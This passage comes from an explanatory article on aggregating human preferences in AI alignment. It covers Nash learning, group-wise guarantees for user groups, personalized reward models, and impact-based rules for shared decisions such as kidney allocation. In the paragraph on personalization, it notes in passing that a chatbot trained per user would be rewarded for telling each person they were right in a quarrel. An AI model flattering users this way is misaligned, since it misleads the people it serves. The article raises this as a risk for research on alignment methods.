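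Their argument shows that a developer who wants to protect the worst-off must first decide what counts as being equally well off. It doesn't show that protecting them is wrong, because the limits of comparison data are no reason to care less about them. Shirali and colleagues also prove that no one can learn the average from anonymous comparisons. The average becomes easier to estimate if the developer knows which comparisons came from the same person, even with only two per person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some further assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of user and how common each is.

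### Giving different people different answers

Many of these conflicts arise only because everyone gets the same answer. If the system in the example could give *x* to the majority and *y* to the minority, the average would be 0.76, higher than with either answer alone, and neither group would be worse off.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning in this direction. Its method uses what a system already knows about a user, such as account settings, to decide which groups the user belongs to. These groups overlap and may want different things. For example, a user may be both a beginner and a Spanish speaker. Training a separate model for each combination of groups would require up to 1,024 models for ten groups, most with very little data. The method instead keeps one policy for each group, blends the policies of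 all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after that user's single comparison.

The resulting model has the same limit on distortion for every group that Nash learning has for the whole population. If most of a group's members share a favourite answer, the limit is much lower and the distortion approaches 1, meaning no loss. The researchers tested this by simulating one comparison per person from real ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 under the new method, so the group got 93% of what was possible instead of 78%.

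The method works only for groups that someone has named in advance and that the system can recognise. A minority that nobody listed gets no guarantee of its own. A guarantee for a listed group that makes up 1% of users requires data from about a hundred times as many users as a guarantee for the whole population. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the method does no better in the worst case than giving everyone the same policy.

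Halpern and colleagues also describe methods that learn a separate reward function for each person. These methods usually express each person's tastes as a mixture of a few common patterns, because one person provides too little data to train a whole model. Halpern and colleagues warn that such personalization could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. A chatbot that learned separately from Ben and Chloe would be rewarded for telling each of them that they were right about their quarrel. Shirali and colleagues think a single policy may be better where accuracy or safety matters more than individual taste.

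### Decisions that everyone has to share

Personalising a model can't settle who gets a donated kidney, because giving it to one patient means another goes without. For such decisions, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) works out how strongly a model's choices affect each person.

They describe each decision by a list of features, and each person's preferences by the weight that person gives each feature. A model's impact is how much of each feature its choices deliver on average, compared with deciding by coin toss. Suppose a model for allocating kidneys adds two years of life per transplant but picks patients who have waited one year less. Someone who gives a weight of 3 to years of life and 1 to waiting time gets 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 from this model. Someone with weights of 1 and 4 gets 1 × 2 − 4 × 1 =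 −2 and would prefer the coin toss.

A designer can now look for the impact with the highest total that keeps everyone's loss below a chosen limit. In this example, a rule that nobody may do worse than a coin toss would exclude the model, even though its total is positive. Maximin is the special case with the strictest possible limit, so a designer can choose a rule between maximin and the plain total. Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate such rules with people's real preferences about kidneys, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. The approach requires a fixed list of features that captures what people care about, and someone still has to choose the limit.

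It also requires knowing how strong each person's preferences are. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone has the same β, and Shirali and colleagues likewise assume that everyone chooses with the same amount of noise. Under this assumption, the more consistently someone chooses, the more they appear to care, so careless clicking looks like indifference. If Chloe reads more attentively than Ana, a method based on this assumption will overestimate how much more the summaries matter to Chloe.

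Asking people directly has problems too. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) notes that people are often unsure how to rate an answer on a scale, and proposes asking how much they would pay for the better answer. Money is a familiar unit, but £10 means much less to a rich person than to a poor one, so adding up the payments would give the rich more influence. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time people take to choose also carries information about how strongly they feel.

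However preference strength is measured, people have a reason to exaggerate if stronger preferences count for more. Wojtowicz and colleagues examine rules under which nobody can gain by lying. One is a majority vote that ignores preference strength, and another is to follow the preferences of one person chosen at random. In the example with two answers, a vote gives everyone *x*, with an average utility of 0.36. Following a random person gives *x* 60% of the time and *y* 40% of the time, for an average of about 0.50. Both fall short of the 0.70 that *y* would provide, because neither rule takes into account that the minority cares more.
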